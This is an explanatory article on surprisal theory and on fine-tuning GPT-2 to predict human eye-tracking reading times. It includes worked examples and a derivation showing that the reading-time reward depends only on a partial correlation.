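# Training language models on human reading times: what the reward measures and what it produces

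## What are reading times, and why should a language model predict them?

A reading time is the time a person spends on one word of a text, typically a few hundred milliseconds. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have collected reading times for decades because readers spend longer on some words than on others. Long and rare words take more time, as do words the reader did not expect at that point in the sentence. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, computes how probable each word is given the words before it. These probabilities partly predict reading times, since people on average spend longer on words to which the model assigns a lower probability.

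For most of the past two decades, researchers compared existing language models to see which best predicted human reading times. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) instead adjusted a model so that its probabilities predicted reading times better. The reasons for doing this come from an older theory of how people read.

### Word probabilities and surprisal

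A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, given the words so far, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The children went outside to", a good model of English gives most of the probability to "play", some to "eat" or "look", and very little to "negotiate". The simplest models estimate these probabilities by counting. A trigram model, for instance, looks up how often each word followed the previous two in a large body of text. Neural models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, compute the probabilities from a much longer stretch of preceding text, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each making the word that actually came next a little more probable.

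The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A word that is certain to appear has a surprisal of zero. Neural models often split a word into pieces and predict each piece in turn. The probabilities of the pieces multiply, so their surprisals add up to the surprisal of the word. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give surprisal in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

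Perplexity, the usual measure of how good a language model is, is also calculated from surprisal. It is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits over a text, and lower is better. A model that averages 5 bits per word has a perplexity of 32, which is equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely words each time.

### How researchers measure reading time

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking, many times a second. During reading, the eyes pause on one spot and then jump to another. Each pause is called a fixation, and the reader takes in almost nothing during the jumps. Software has to find the fixations in the recorded coordinates and assign each one to a word. In *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of the available datasets, Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) point out that the fixations found depend on the software's settings, such as whether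 the minimum fixation length is 50 or 150 milliseconds.

Several measures come out of the same recording. Suppose someone reads "The children went outside to play" and the eyes land on "outside" for 220 milliseconds, shift slightly within the word and rest for another 80, skip over "to", land on "play", and then jump back to "outside" for 150 more. (The numbers are invented.) For the word "outside":

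- First fixation duration is 220 milliseconds, the length of the first fixation alone.
- Gaze duration is 300 milliseconds, the total time the eyes rest on the word from first landing on it to first leaving it.
- Total reading time is 450 milliseconds, which includes the return visit.

The word "to" has no gaze duration because the reader skipped it, and studies commonly leave skipped words out of the analysis. Most work that trains language models on reading times uses gaze duration.

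Self-paced reading needs only a computer with a keyboard. The text starts masked, the reader presses a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. The method is cheap and researchers can run it over the internet, but it is less like ordinary reading because readers can't skip words.

Either way, the data are scarce compared with the billions of words on which developers train language models. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) combines eight public English reading datasets, which total 118,134 words, nearly half of them from a single Agatha Christie novel.

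### Surprisal theory

Surprisal theory is the hypothesis that the effort of processing a word grows linearly with its surprisal for the reader. It is not obvious why effort should follow the logarithm of the word's probability rather than the probability itself, but several arguments support the logarithm.

The earliest account comes from Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*. A grammar whose rules carry probabilities assigns a probability to every possible sentence structure, and each new word rules some of those structures out. Hale proposed that the work of reading is ruling out these structures. A word's surprisal measures this work. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of the structures still possible before the word to the total after it. Hale applied the idea to "the horse raced past the barn fell", a garden-path sentence,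 which leads readers into a wrong grammatical analysis that a later word overturns. Up to "barn", nearly everyone thinks the horse is doing the racing. "Fell" leaves only the less likely reading, in which someone raced the horse past the barn. In Hale's small grammar, the total probability of the remaining structures drops more than tenfold at "fell", which is also where readers have trouble.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, usually cited by its journal date of 2008, reached the same quantity without committing to a grammar. On this account a reader in mid-sentence holds a set of beliefs: a probability for every complete interpretation the sentence might turn out to have. Each word forces an update, and Levy stipulated that the difficulty of a word is the size of that update. The measure of size is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how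 far one probability distribution lies from another. For old beliefs p and new beliefs q over interpretations T, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(T) · log [ q(T) / p(T) ],

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate.

A small case shows why this comes out equal to surprisal. Let a reader entertain four interpretations with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and let the next word be compatible only with the last two. The reader's probability for that word was therefore 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and its surprisal is 2 bits. Once the word has appeared, the two survivors share all the probability and stand at 1/2 each. Both have grown by a factor of 4, the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, and the average over the new beliefs is 2 bits. Levy's proof is the general version of this. Every surviving interpretation grows by the same factor, 1 divided by the probability of the word, so the weighted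 average of the logarithms is just the logarithm of that factor:

D(new beliefs‖old beliefs) = log [ 1 / P(word) ] = −log P(word).

The identity is exact as long as nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's beliefs at the same moment. But it is purely mathematical. The only psychological claim is the assumption that effort equals the KL divergence, and someone who measures mental work differently has no reason to accept the conclusion.

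Levy pointed out that, if the theory is right, surprisal is a "causal bottleneck", meaning that grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world affect the difficulty of a word only by changing its probability. Two systems that assign the same probabilities then make the same predictions about reading, even if they work differently inside. This is why researchers can use GPT-2, which contains no explicit grammar, as a stand-in for a reader. But on this theory, researchers can learn at most a reader's probabilities from reading times, not the process that produces them.

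### Is the relation really linear?

A natural alternative to surprisal theory is that readers guess the next word and slow down by a fixed amount when they guess wrong. Average reading time would then fall in a straight line as *probability* rises. A one-in-a-thousand word and a one-in-a-million word would take almost the same time to read, since readers would nearly always guess wrong in both cases. Under surprisal theory, the one-in-a-million word takes longer than the one-in-a-thousand word by as much as the one-in-a-thousand word takes longer than a certain word. Comparing reading times on improbable words can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

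Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, tested how reading time depends on a word's probability using two datasets. The first contained 166,522 gaze durations from 10 people who each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text. The second contained 51,552 self-paced reading times from students reading short passages of American English. Smith and Levy estimated the probabilities with a trigram model that also had a memory for recently used words. Their regression could fit a curve of any shape, but it showed reading time rising linearly with surprisal, from near-certain words to one-in-a-million words, with slowdowns in the tens of milliseconds. In eye tracking, the slowdown began on the unexpected word and continued into the next. In self-paced reading, it began only on the following word and continued for two more. The total slowdown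 was nearly identical for the two methods.

*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far. It used six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points, took word probabilities from five language models, and compared how well different curves predicted reading times held back from the fitting. A linear function of surprisal predicted them better than a linear function of probability or of surprisal raised to various powers. A curve free to take any shape did no better than the linear function of surprisal. Outside English, *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) also found a linear relation between surprisal and gaze duration.

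Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) found that reading time followed raw probability, as the guessing account predicts. They used specially constructed sentences and estimated the probabilities from people's guesses. This result now looks weak. Surprisal fitted better when Shain and colleagues reanalysed the data with GPT-2's probabilities. In *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) tracked readers' eye movements on the same sentences and also found that reading times followed the logarithm of probability.

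Meister and colleagues (2021) and Hoover and colleagues (2022) argue for the opposite departure, in which very surprising words take longer to read than a straight line predicts. This is harder to dismiss, because Shain and colleagues saw the same upward bend in the one self-paced dataset Hoover used, though not across their datasets as a whole. They also saw it when the probabilities came from the larger models GPT-J and GPT-3. They suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the test texts in training and so given the hardest words too high a probability, which would bend the curve artificially. The straight line is the best-supported choice and a reasonable working assumption, but the shape depends partly on which model supplies the probabilities, and mildly curved alternatives often fit almost as well.

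### The human language model

Surprisal theory is about a word's surprisal for a human reader, not for GPT-2. It assumes that readers have something like a language model of their own, called the human language model, which assigns probabilities to upcoming words. Kiegeland and colleagues describe it as a theoretical construct that nobody can observe directly. People cannot report, for example, that "negotiate" had a probability of 0.0003. Researchers can observe behaviour, but to infer probabilities from it they must assume how the two are connected. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) calls such an assumption a linking hypothesis, and the straight line on the previous pages is an example.

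The cloze task is the most direct attempt to measure these probabilities. Participants see the beginning of a sentence and write down how it continues, and the share who produce a given word serves as its probability. For "The children went outside to", more than 90% write "play". The method works well for such probable words but fails for improbable ones. If a word has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and 100 people respond, the chance that none of them writes it is about 90%. The estimated probability is then zero, which means infinite surprisal. If one person does write it, the estimate is 1 in 100, which gives a surprisal of 6.6 bits instead of the true 10. Shain and colleagues estimate that matching the precision of a language model would take millions of responses for every context.

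Such errors are tiny in absolute terms, so they would matter little if reading effort depended linearly on probability. But they are a serious problem for surprisal theory, which predicts the same change in effort between probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0099 as between 0.01 and 0.99, as Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. Improbable words are also too common to set aside. *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* reports cloze scores for all 2,689 words of 55 passages, and only 5% of the content words were highly predictable. Researchers also disagree about whether writing a continuation at leisure draws on the same mental processes as reading at speed, so even an enormous cloze study might measure something slightly different from prediction during reading.

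Language models avoid the sampling problem because they give a usable number for every word, however rare. That number reflects text statistics rather than a person's expectations. Shain and colleagues still found that GPT-2's surprisal predicted reading times at least as well as surprisal from human guesses did on the one dataset in their study with cloze responses for every word.

### Scoring a model against readers

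To say that one model predicts reading times better than another, researchers need a score that does not give it credit for the obvious. Long words take longer to read, and long words also tend to be improbable, so a raw correlation between surprisal and reading time would flatter any model. The standard solution is to fit two regressions. The baseline regression predicts each reading time from the baseline predictors, mainly the word's length and its overall frequency in the language. The other uses the same predictors plus the model's surprisal. Each regression treats actual times as scattered in a bell curve around its prediction, so it assigns every observed time a likelihood. Reading-time fit is the average gain per word:

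fit = average of [ log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it ].

The papers call this delta log-likelihood. Suppose a reader spends 300 milliseconds on a word, the baseline regression predicts 250, the regression with surprisal predicts 280, and both bell curves have a standard deviation of 100. The gain for that word is (50² − 20²) / (2 × 100²), or about 0.1 nats. Averages over a dataset are much smaller, because surprisal worsens the prediction for many words and improves it for only somewhat more. Kiegeland and colleagues plot their averages in hundredths of a nat. Researchers normally fit the regressions on one part of the data and compute the score on another, so that fitting noise doesn't raise the score.

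Waiting for language models to get better at predicting text is evidently not enough to reach the human language model. In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues compared more than two dozen models and found that those with lower perplexity generally fitted reading times better. This trend did not hold as models grew. In the comparison by Shain and colleagues, the smallest version of GPT-2 fitted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and much lower perplexity.

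The alternative is to fine-tune a model to predict reading times directly. Fine-tuning means training a model further after its main training, on a smaller set of data and towards a particular goal. Kiegeland and colleagues fine-tuned a model to improve a linear prediction of reading times. To keep it close to the original, they used KL divergence, which here measures how much the two models' word probabilities differ. They reasoned that a model that predicts human reading data more accurately will also more closely resemble the human language model.

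According to surprisal theory, if a model had exactly a reader's probabilities, its surprisals would predict the reader's times as well as any word probabilities could. But a change that improves the prediction doesn't necessarily move the model towards those probabilities, because the model might also improve by learning something else that slows readers down. This leaves open whether a model adjusted to predict reading times better comes closer to the human language model or only fits the reading times more closely.

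## How is a language model trained on reading times?

The training data are sentences that people read while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. Kiegeland and colleagues start from an ordinary GPT-2 and repeat the same step thousands of times:

1. Take a sentence and compute the model's surprisal for each word.
2. Fit the linear regression that best predicts the sentence's reading times from each word's surprisal, frequency and length.
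3. Compute the average squared error of these predictions. The reward is this error with a minus sign, so a smaller error means a higher reward.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the reward.

The reading times, frequencies and lengths stay fixed throughout. The model can raise the reward only by giving words different probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose readers spent the times below on the four words of "The gardener watered roses". These times are invented, and the example predicts reading time from surprisal alone to keep the arithmetic short.

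| Word | Surprisal (bits) | Reading time (ms) | Predicted time (ms) | Actual minus predicted (ms) | Surprisal after the step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 200 | 202 | −2 | 1.96 |
| gardener | 8 | 310 | 298 | +12 | 8.24 |
| watered | 6 | 240 | 266 | −26 | 5.48 |
| roses | 4 | 250 | 234 | +16 | 4.32 |

The best straight line through these points starts at 170 milliseconds and rises by 16 milliseconds per bit. Its average squared error is 270, so the reward is −270. Readers spent longer on "roses" than the line predicts, so training lowers the word's probability from 6.3% to 5%. They spent less time on "watered" than predicted, so training raises its probability from 1.6% to 2.2%. After these changes, the best line steepens slightly to 16.7 milliseconds per bit, and the average squared error falls to 122.

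Real steps are much smaller, and they can't set each word's surprisal separately. The model computes every probability from the same parameters, so a change that makes "roses" less probable here also shifts probabilities in other sentences. Training on a few hundred sentences can therefore improve predictions for new ones, and it can also make the model worse at predicting text.

### The reward and the drift penalty

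Let θ stand for all the parameters of the language model. For a sentence of N words, let tₙ be the reading time of word n, and let xₙ be the list of its predictors: its surprisal under the model, its frequency, its length and a constant, since even a fully expected word takes some time to read. Frequency enters as the negative logarithm of the word's overall probability in English, regardless of context. The regression has one coefficient for each predictor. If β is the list of coefficients, the predicted time xₙ·β is the sum of each predictor multiplied by its coefficient. The reward is

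r(θ) = − min over β of (1/N) Σ (tₙ − xₙ·β)².

The "min" means that the reward always uses the coefficients with the smallest error. Finding them requires no trial and error, because there is a formula for them:

β* = (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹ Xᵀt.

Here X is a matrix with one row per word and one column per predictor, Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, t is the column of reading times, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ridge constant ρ is 0.00001. Without it, the inverse might not exist, such as when a very short sentence has fewer words than the regression has coefficients. In ordinary cases the constant is too small to make a noticeable difference.

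The full objective subtracts a drift penalty:

J(θ) = r(θ) − λ · φ(θ),

φ(θ) = average over contexts c of Σ p₀(w|c) · log [ p₀(w|c) / p_θ(w|c) ].

The context c is the text before a word, and the sum runs over every word w that could come next. The original model gives w the probability p₀(w|c), and the model in training gives it p_θ(w|c). The penalty φ is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. It grows fastest when the trained model gives a near-zero probability to a word that the original model gave a high probability.

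λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kiegeland and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments, so only the small step size and the limited number of steps kept the model near the original. In additional experiments they tried 5, 50 and 500. These values are much larger than usual because the reward is in squared milliseconds and often runs into the thousands. With λ at 500, one unit of divergence reduces the score as much as a rise in the average squared error from 3,500 to 4,000, which is a rise in the typical error from 59 to 63 milliseconds.

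### How the gradient passes through the regression

Training the model requires the gradient of the reward, which is how much the reward would change if each parameter changed slightly. Changing the parameters changes the surprisals, which in turn changes the best coefficients for the regression. Kiegeland and colleagues therefore treat the coefficients as a function of the model's parameters. The formula for β* consists of ordinary matrix operations, so the software can differentiate through it as it does through the rest of the network.

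The change in the coefficients matters very little because the best coefficients minimize the error, and at that minimum a tiny change in any coefficient leaves the error almost unchanged. *Train Like a (Var)Pro* (2020) uses the same property to train neural networks more generally. Its method, variable projection, solves for the linear part of a model exactly and trains the rest with gradients, without differentiating through that solution.

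What remains is a simple rule. Let b be the fitted coefficient for surprisal and eₙ the actual minus the predicted time for word n. If the surprisal of word n rises by a small amount, the average squared error changes by that amount multiplied by

−(2/N) · b · eₙ.

For "roses" in the example, this is −(2/4) × 16 × 16 = −128, so raising its surprisal by 0.01 bits lowers the average squared error by about 1.3. When b is positive, training raises the surprisal of words that took longer than predicted and lowers the surprisal of words that took less time. If b is negative in a sentence, training does the opposite.

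Ordinary training lowers the surprisal of every word in the text. The reward instead pushes surprisal up for some words and down for others, and these pushes cancel out within a sentence because the errors of a regression with a constant add up to zero. The reward therefore does not push the model to predict text better overall, which is why there is a drift penalty.

### One regression per sentence

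Kiegeland and colleagues' settings imply that they fit a separate set of regression coefficients to each sentence, though they don't state this outright. They split the texts into sentences and use a batch size of 1, so the model processes one sentence at a time. They also explain that they couldn't rescale the predictors across the whole dataset because surprisals were available only for one batch at a time. The software combines the gradients from two sentences before it updates the model, but this doesn't merge the two regressions.

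A training sentence contains about 17 to 21 words on average, depending on the dataset, which is very little data for estimating four coefficients. If a 20-word sentence has typical prediction errors of 60 milliseconds and its surprisals have a standard deviation of 4 bits, a rough calculation puts the standard error of the surprisal coefficient at no less than 60 / (4 × √20), or about 3.4 milliseconds per bit. Smith and Levy found slowdowns in the tens of milliseconds over a range of about 20 bits, so the effect itself is only a few milliseconds per bit. In many sentences the fitted coefficient must therefore be far too large, close to zero or negative. This adds noise to the model's updates, though averaging over thousands of steps reduces it.

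For evaluation, Kiegeland and colleagues instead used regressions fitted to most of the test words at once, computing reading-time fit on held-out text every 50 steps. Yoshida and colleagues later fitted to many sentences during training too, using garden-path sentences.

### The models, texts and readers

Kiegeland and colleagues trained the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, which have 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. They used three English eye-tracking datasets, called corpora:

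| Corpus | Text | Readers | Training sentences | Training words | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | Newspaper articles | 10 | 980 | about 20,900 | 5 |
| Provo | Short passages of fiction and non-fiction | 84 | 56 | about 1,100 | 89 |
| ZuCo | Wikipedia sentences and film reviews | 30 | 451 | about 7,800 | 11 |

They removed duplicate sentences and sentences of fewer than four words, and set aside 40% of each corpus for testing. They then drew three random training sets, each containing 70% of the remaining data, and trained a separate model on each. They tested every model on all three corpora.

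Each run lasted 5,000 steps, with one sentence per step and 2,500 updates in total. The number of steps was the same for every corpus, so a model trained on Provo went through the corpus's 56 sentences about 89 times, while a model trained on Dundee went through that corpus about five times. The runs took between 12 minutes and four hours on consumer graphics cards.

The target for each word is its average gaze duration across all readers of the corpus. This averaging removes differences between individuals before training starts, so training fits the model to an average reader.

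Kiegeland and colleagues dropped words with a reading time of zero. When reading times are averaged across readers, this removes only words that every reader skipped. There are 854 such words in Dundee, 176 in ZuCo and none in Provo, where 84 people read each passage.

When only some readers skipped a word, their skips probably still count towards the average as zeros. *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior* (Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues, 2021) reports an average first fixation of 121 milliseconds for Dundee, although it gives 220 to 250 milliseconds as the normal length of a fixation. About 60% of readers fixated the average Dundee word, and 60% of 220 is 132, so counting skips as zeros would explain most of the difference. ZuCo's average of 77 milliseconds is too low for skipping alone to explain. If skips do count as zeros, a word that half the readers skip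 and the other half look at for 240 milliseconds has a "gaze duration" of 120 milliseconds. The model is then learning a mix of how long people look at a word and how often they look at it.

Two simplifications affect what the model learns from these times:

- The regression has no terms for preceding words. Kiegeland and colleagues justify this by noting that slowdowns carry over to later words less in eye tracking than in self-paced reading, but they acknowledge it as a limitation. In Smith and Levy's eye-tracking data, the slowdown did continue into the next word. When that happens, the next word takes longer than its own properties predict, and training makes it less probable even if readers fully expected it.
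- The model computes surprisal from the current sentence alone, while the readers of Dundee and Provo had also read the sentences before it. A name that an article has already mentioned several times may be easy for readers to expect and almost impossible for the model to predict.

### What the method borrows from direct preference optimisation

Kiegeland and colleagues took the idea from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. Before DPO, the standard approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers asked people which of two answers they preferred, trained a separate reward model to predict these choices, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do without the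 separate reward model.

Both approaches rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a simple statistical model of choice. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual objective of a high score minus a drift penalty with strength λ. For any way of scoring answers, there is a formula for the language model that is best by this objective. It multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving this formula for the score gives

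r(A) = λ · log [ p_θ(A) / p₀(A) ] + a constant,

where p₀ and p_θ are again the original and the trained model. The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. Developers can therefore read the scores off the language model itself and adjust its parameters until the Bradley–Terry model predicts people's choices as well as possible. Suppose λ is 1, and the trained model is twice as likely as the original to give answer A and half as likely to give answer B. The predicted probability that people prefer A is then 2 / (2 + ½), or 80%.

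Reading-time training has the same structure as DPO. Both methods start from a simple statistical model of human data and compute its inputs from the language model's probabilities. They then change the language model to improve the statistical model's fit, so developers don't train the statistical model separately. Kiegeland and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with linear regression because DPO needs pairs of answers with a winner and a loser, and a reading time is a single number.

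The resemblance to DPO doesn't go much further. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's formula from the whole objective, including the drift penalty. Kiegeland and colleagues left the penalty out when they solved for the regression coefficients, and suggest that later work could follow DPO more closely. Their drift penalty also runs in the opposite direction from DPO's, which averages over the trained model's probabilities and so is most severe when the trained model favours answers that the original would almost never give. Mathematically, reading-time training is closer to variable projection than to DPO.

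Reading times also differ from preferences in what they indicate. Preference data record which of two answers is better, and DPO makes that answer more probable relative to the other. A long reading time indicates only that a word should have a higher surprisal than the model gave it, if surprisal is what slowed the readers down, and not that the word is good or bad.

### In what sense is it a reward?

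In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. Language models produce text by choosing one word after another, and a gradient can't pass through these choices, so developers need algorithms that have the model generate many answers and learn from their scores. The model may find high-scoring answers that nobody anticipated.

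In reading-time training, the model assigns probabilities to sentences that people have already written. It does not generate text or explore alternatives. The reward is a smooth function of those probabilities, so gradients pass through it directly. It is an ordinary loss, a quantity that training minimizes, with its sign reversed. The word "reward" comes from the method's origin in work on human preferences.

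In their derivation, Kiegeland and colleagues define the reward as an average over text drawn from the original GPT-2. They had no reading times for such text, so they used the human-written sentences in the three corpora instead and left it to future work to examine the substitution. They point to a newer dataset, EMTeC, which records people's eye movements as they read machine-generated text.

Training on GPT-2's output would still not be reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the text would come from the original model and stay the same while the trained model changed. The regression and the gradient work the same way whoever wrote the sentences. But because the training text is newspapers, stories, encyclopaedia articles and film reviews instead, the model learns only from how people read those, and gets no information about how they would read the text it generates.

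## What does the reading-time reward measure mathematically?

Within a sentence, the reward depends only on how strongly the language model's surprisals correlate with the reading times after accounting for word length and frequency. Kiegeland and colleagues don't describe the reward this way, but a few lines of algebra derive this result from their formula, which defines the reward as a prediction error. A correlation contains much less information than a full set of word probabilities, so very different language models can earn the same reward.

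### From prediction error to correlation

Suppose a regression predicts the reading time of each word in a sentence from only the baseline predictors, which are frequency, length and a constant. Its error for a word is that word's leftover time, meaning how much longer or shorter readers spent on the word than its length and frequency predict. A second regression predicts each word's surprisal from the same baseline predictors, and its errors are the leftover surprisals. A word with a leftover surprisal of 2 bits is 2 bits more surprising than its length and frequency predict.

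Adding surprisal to the baseline regression reduces the error exactly as much as predicting the leftover times from the leftover surprisals, where "leftover" means the part that the baseline predictors can't reproduce. This is a standard result about least squares. The part of surprisal that the baseline predictors can reproduce adds nothing, because the regression already contains those predictors.

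Let uₙ be the leftover surprisal of word n and vₙ its leftover time. The best slope is

b = Σ uₙvₙ / Σ uₙ²,

and the squared error that remains is

Σ (vₙ − b·uₙ)² = Σ vₙ² − (Σ uₙvₙ)² / Σ uₙ².

The partial correlation r between surprisal and reading time is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of leftovers:

r = Σ uₙvₙ / √(Σ uₙ² · Σ vₙ²).

Substituting it into the previous line gives

reward = − (1/N) · Σ vₙ² · (1 − r²).

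Here r is a correlation, not the reward r(θ). The formula omits the ridge constant, which would matter only if the leftover surprisals were almost all zero.

Reading times, frequencies and lengths stay fixed during training, so the leftover times do too. r² is the only part of the reward the model can change, so maximizing the reward means maximizing r². In the earlier example of "The gardener watered roses", where the only baseline predictor was the constant, the training step raised r² from 0.83 to 0.92.

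### A worked example

Take a sentence of six words with these invented leftovers:

| Word | Leftover surprisal (bits) | Leftover time (ms) | Predicted leftover time (ms) | Error (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −30 | −12 | −18 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| 4 | −2 | −20 | −24 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The products of surprisal and time add up to 120 and the squared surprisals to 10, so the slope is 12 milliseconds per bit. Without surprisal, the squared errors are the squared leftover times, which total 2,800. Adding surprisal reduces the total to 1,360. The share of leftover variance that surprisal explains, r², is therefore 1 − 1,360/2,800, or 0.514. The reward is −1,360/6, or about −227.

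Doubling every leftover surprisal halves the best slope from 12 to 6 milliseconds per bit, so the predictions and the reward stay the same. Reversing the sign of every leftover surprisal instead changes the slope to −12, and the predictions and the reward again stay the same. The reward is therefore as high for a model that assigns high surprisal to exactly the words readers find easy as for one that assigns high surprisal to the words they find hard.

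### Changes that leave the reward the same

More generally, the reward does not change if every surprisal s in the sentence becomes

k·s + a + c·frequency + d·length,

where k is any number except zero and a, c and d are any numbers at all. The regression adjusts its coefficients and arrives at the same predictions.

**Scale.** Doubling a word's surprisal squares its probability, so a probability of 1/4 drops to 1/16. Reading times alone can't distinguish these very different expectations, because surprisal theory doesn't specify how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time.

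This also clarifies a result about temperature scaling, an adjustment that makes a model's predictions more or less evenly spread. It raises every probability in a context to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) reports the improvement in its title. The new surprisal of a word is

s/T + log Σ p(w)^(1/T),

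where the sum runs over every word that could have come next. The first term only changes the scale, so it can't improve the fit of a linear regression. Any improvement must come from the second term, which for T above 1 is larger when the model was less certain about what would come next.

**Frequency and length.** Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, work out a case of this with a different theory of reading. They consider the possibility that reading effort depends on how strongly a word is associated with its context. Their measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more probable the context makes the word. With frequency expressed as a negative logarithm, as in the reward,

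PMI = frequency − surprisal.

Suppose a word has a frequency value of 15 bits and a surprisal of 5 bits, so its PMI is 10 bits. If the regression adds 3 milliseconds per bit of frequency and 4 per bit of surprisal, these two predictors contribute 3 × 15 + 4 × 5 = 65 milliseconds. A regression on frequency and PMI gives the same total with coefficients of 7 and −4, since 7 × 15 − 4 × 10 = 65. Linear regressions that support surprisal theory therefore support the association theory equally well, as Opedal and colleagues point out.

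They also constructed a version of surprisal without its overlap with frequency, much like the leftover surprisal above. In their eye-tracking data from eleven languages, surprisal and frequency correlated at 0.57, so they shared about a third of their variance. The regressions explained exactly as much variance with this predictor as with ordinary surprisal, but much less of it counted as an effect of context. Training on the reading-time reward can improve only this smaller part.

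The size of this part depends on where the word frequencies come from. Kiegeland and colleagues took theirs from wordfreq, a software package that estimates them from text. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequency and surprisal should come from the same language model, and estimates a word's frequency from text that the model generates. With wordfreq's frequencies, the context "The soup was seasoned with" makes "salt" more probable by 11.7 bits and "coriander" by 11.5 bits. With the language model's own frequencies, the amounts are 16.7 bits for "salt" and 22.9 bits for "coriander". In the paper's tests on reading times, changing the source of the frequencies significantly altered how much some predictors contributed.

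Following their advice during training would also change what the reward measures. The frequencies would shift as the model changed, which would shift the leftover times. The model could then raise the reward by changing the baseline predictions as well as by raising r².

The regression uses only the probability of the word that appears in the text at each position, so the reward does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other words. For example, if a model gives "play" a probability of 60% after "The children went outside to", the reward is the same whether the other 40% goes to sensible words such as "eat" and "look" or all of it goes to "negotiate". For later work, Kiegeland and colleagues suggest adding contextual entropy, the average surprisal of all possible next words, to the regression. This would make the reward depend on the other words, but entropy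 is a single number per position, and many different distributions have the same entropy.

### Why a perfect score would not identify the reader's probabilities

If surprisal theory were exactly right and the reading times contained no noise, each time would be a linear function of the word's surprisal for the reader, its length and its frequency. The human language model would then earn the highest possible reward, an r² of 1. So would any model whose surprisals differed from the reader's only by the changes above. One such model would give a probability of 1/4 to every word the reader gave 1/2, and 1/16 to every word the reader gave 1/4.

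Better predictions of reading times therefore don't guarantee a closer match to the human language model, even with perfect data. The mathematics guarantees only that the human language model would be among the models with the best score, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than the reward.

Other data could narrow the choice. For example, cloze probabilities for even a few highly predictable words would help fix the scale and sign of the surprisals. The reading-time reward doesn't use such data.

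### How much variance does a given fit explain?

Reading-time fit has a simple relation to r². The baseline regression has an average squared error of σ², and adding surprisal reduces it to σ²(1 − r²). When the errors follow a bell curve whose width matches their actual spread, the average log-likelihood is −½ ln(error) plus a constant. The constant cancels when one regression's log-likelihood is subtracted from the other's, which leaves

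fit = −½ ln(1 − r²).

For small values, r² is about twice the fit. This conversion is approximate for published scores because researchers compute them on data held out from the regression, where the fitted coefficients predict slightly less accurately.

In the six-word example the fit would be 0.36 nats per word, but real values are far smaller. Before training on reading times, the small GPT-2 had a fit of 0.0078 nats on Dundee, 0.0141 on ZuCo and 0.0214 on Provo. These correspond to 1.5%, 2.8% and 4.2% of the variance that length and frequency leave unexplained.

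### One regression per sentence or one for the whole corpus

Kiegeland and colleagues state that maximizing the reward is equivalent to maximizing reading-time fit. This is true if the reward and the fit both use a single regression for the whole corpus, because fit then rises whenever r² does. Their definition of the reward uses a single set of coefficients, but their training procedure appears to fit new coefficients to every sentence, in which case the two are not equivalent.

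If a second sentence has the same leftover times as the six-word sentence but leftover surprisals with the signs reversed, separate regressions give slopes of 12 and −12 and an r² of 0.514 for each sentence. A single regression for both gives a slope and an r² of zero, because the two relations cancel out. A difference in scale reduces r² less. If the second sentence's leftover surprisals instead keep the original signs but are three times as large, a single regression gives an r² of 0.41, while separate regressions still give 0.514.

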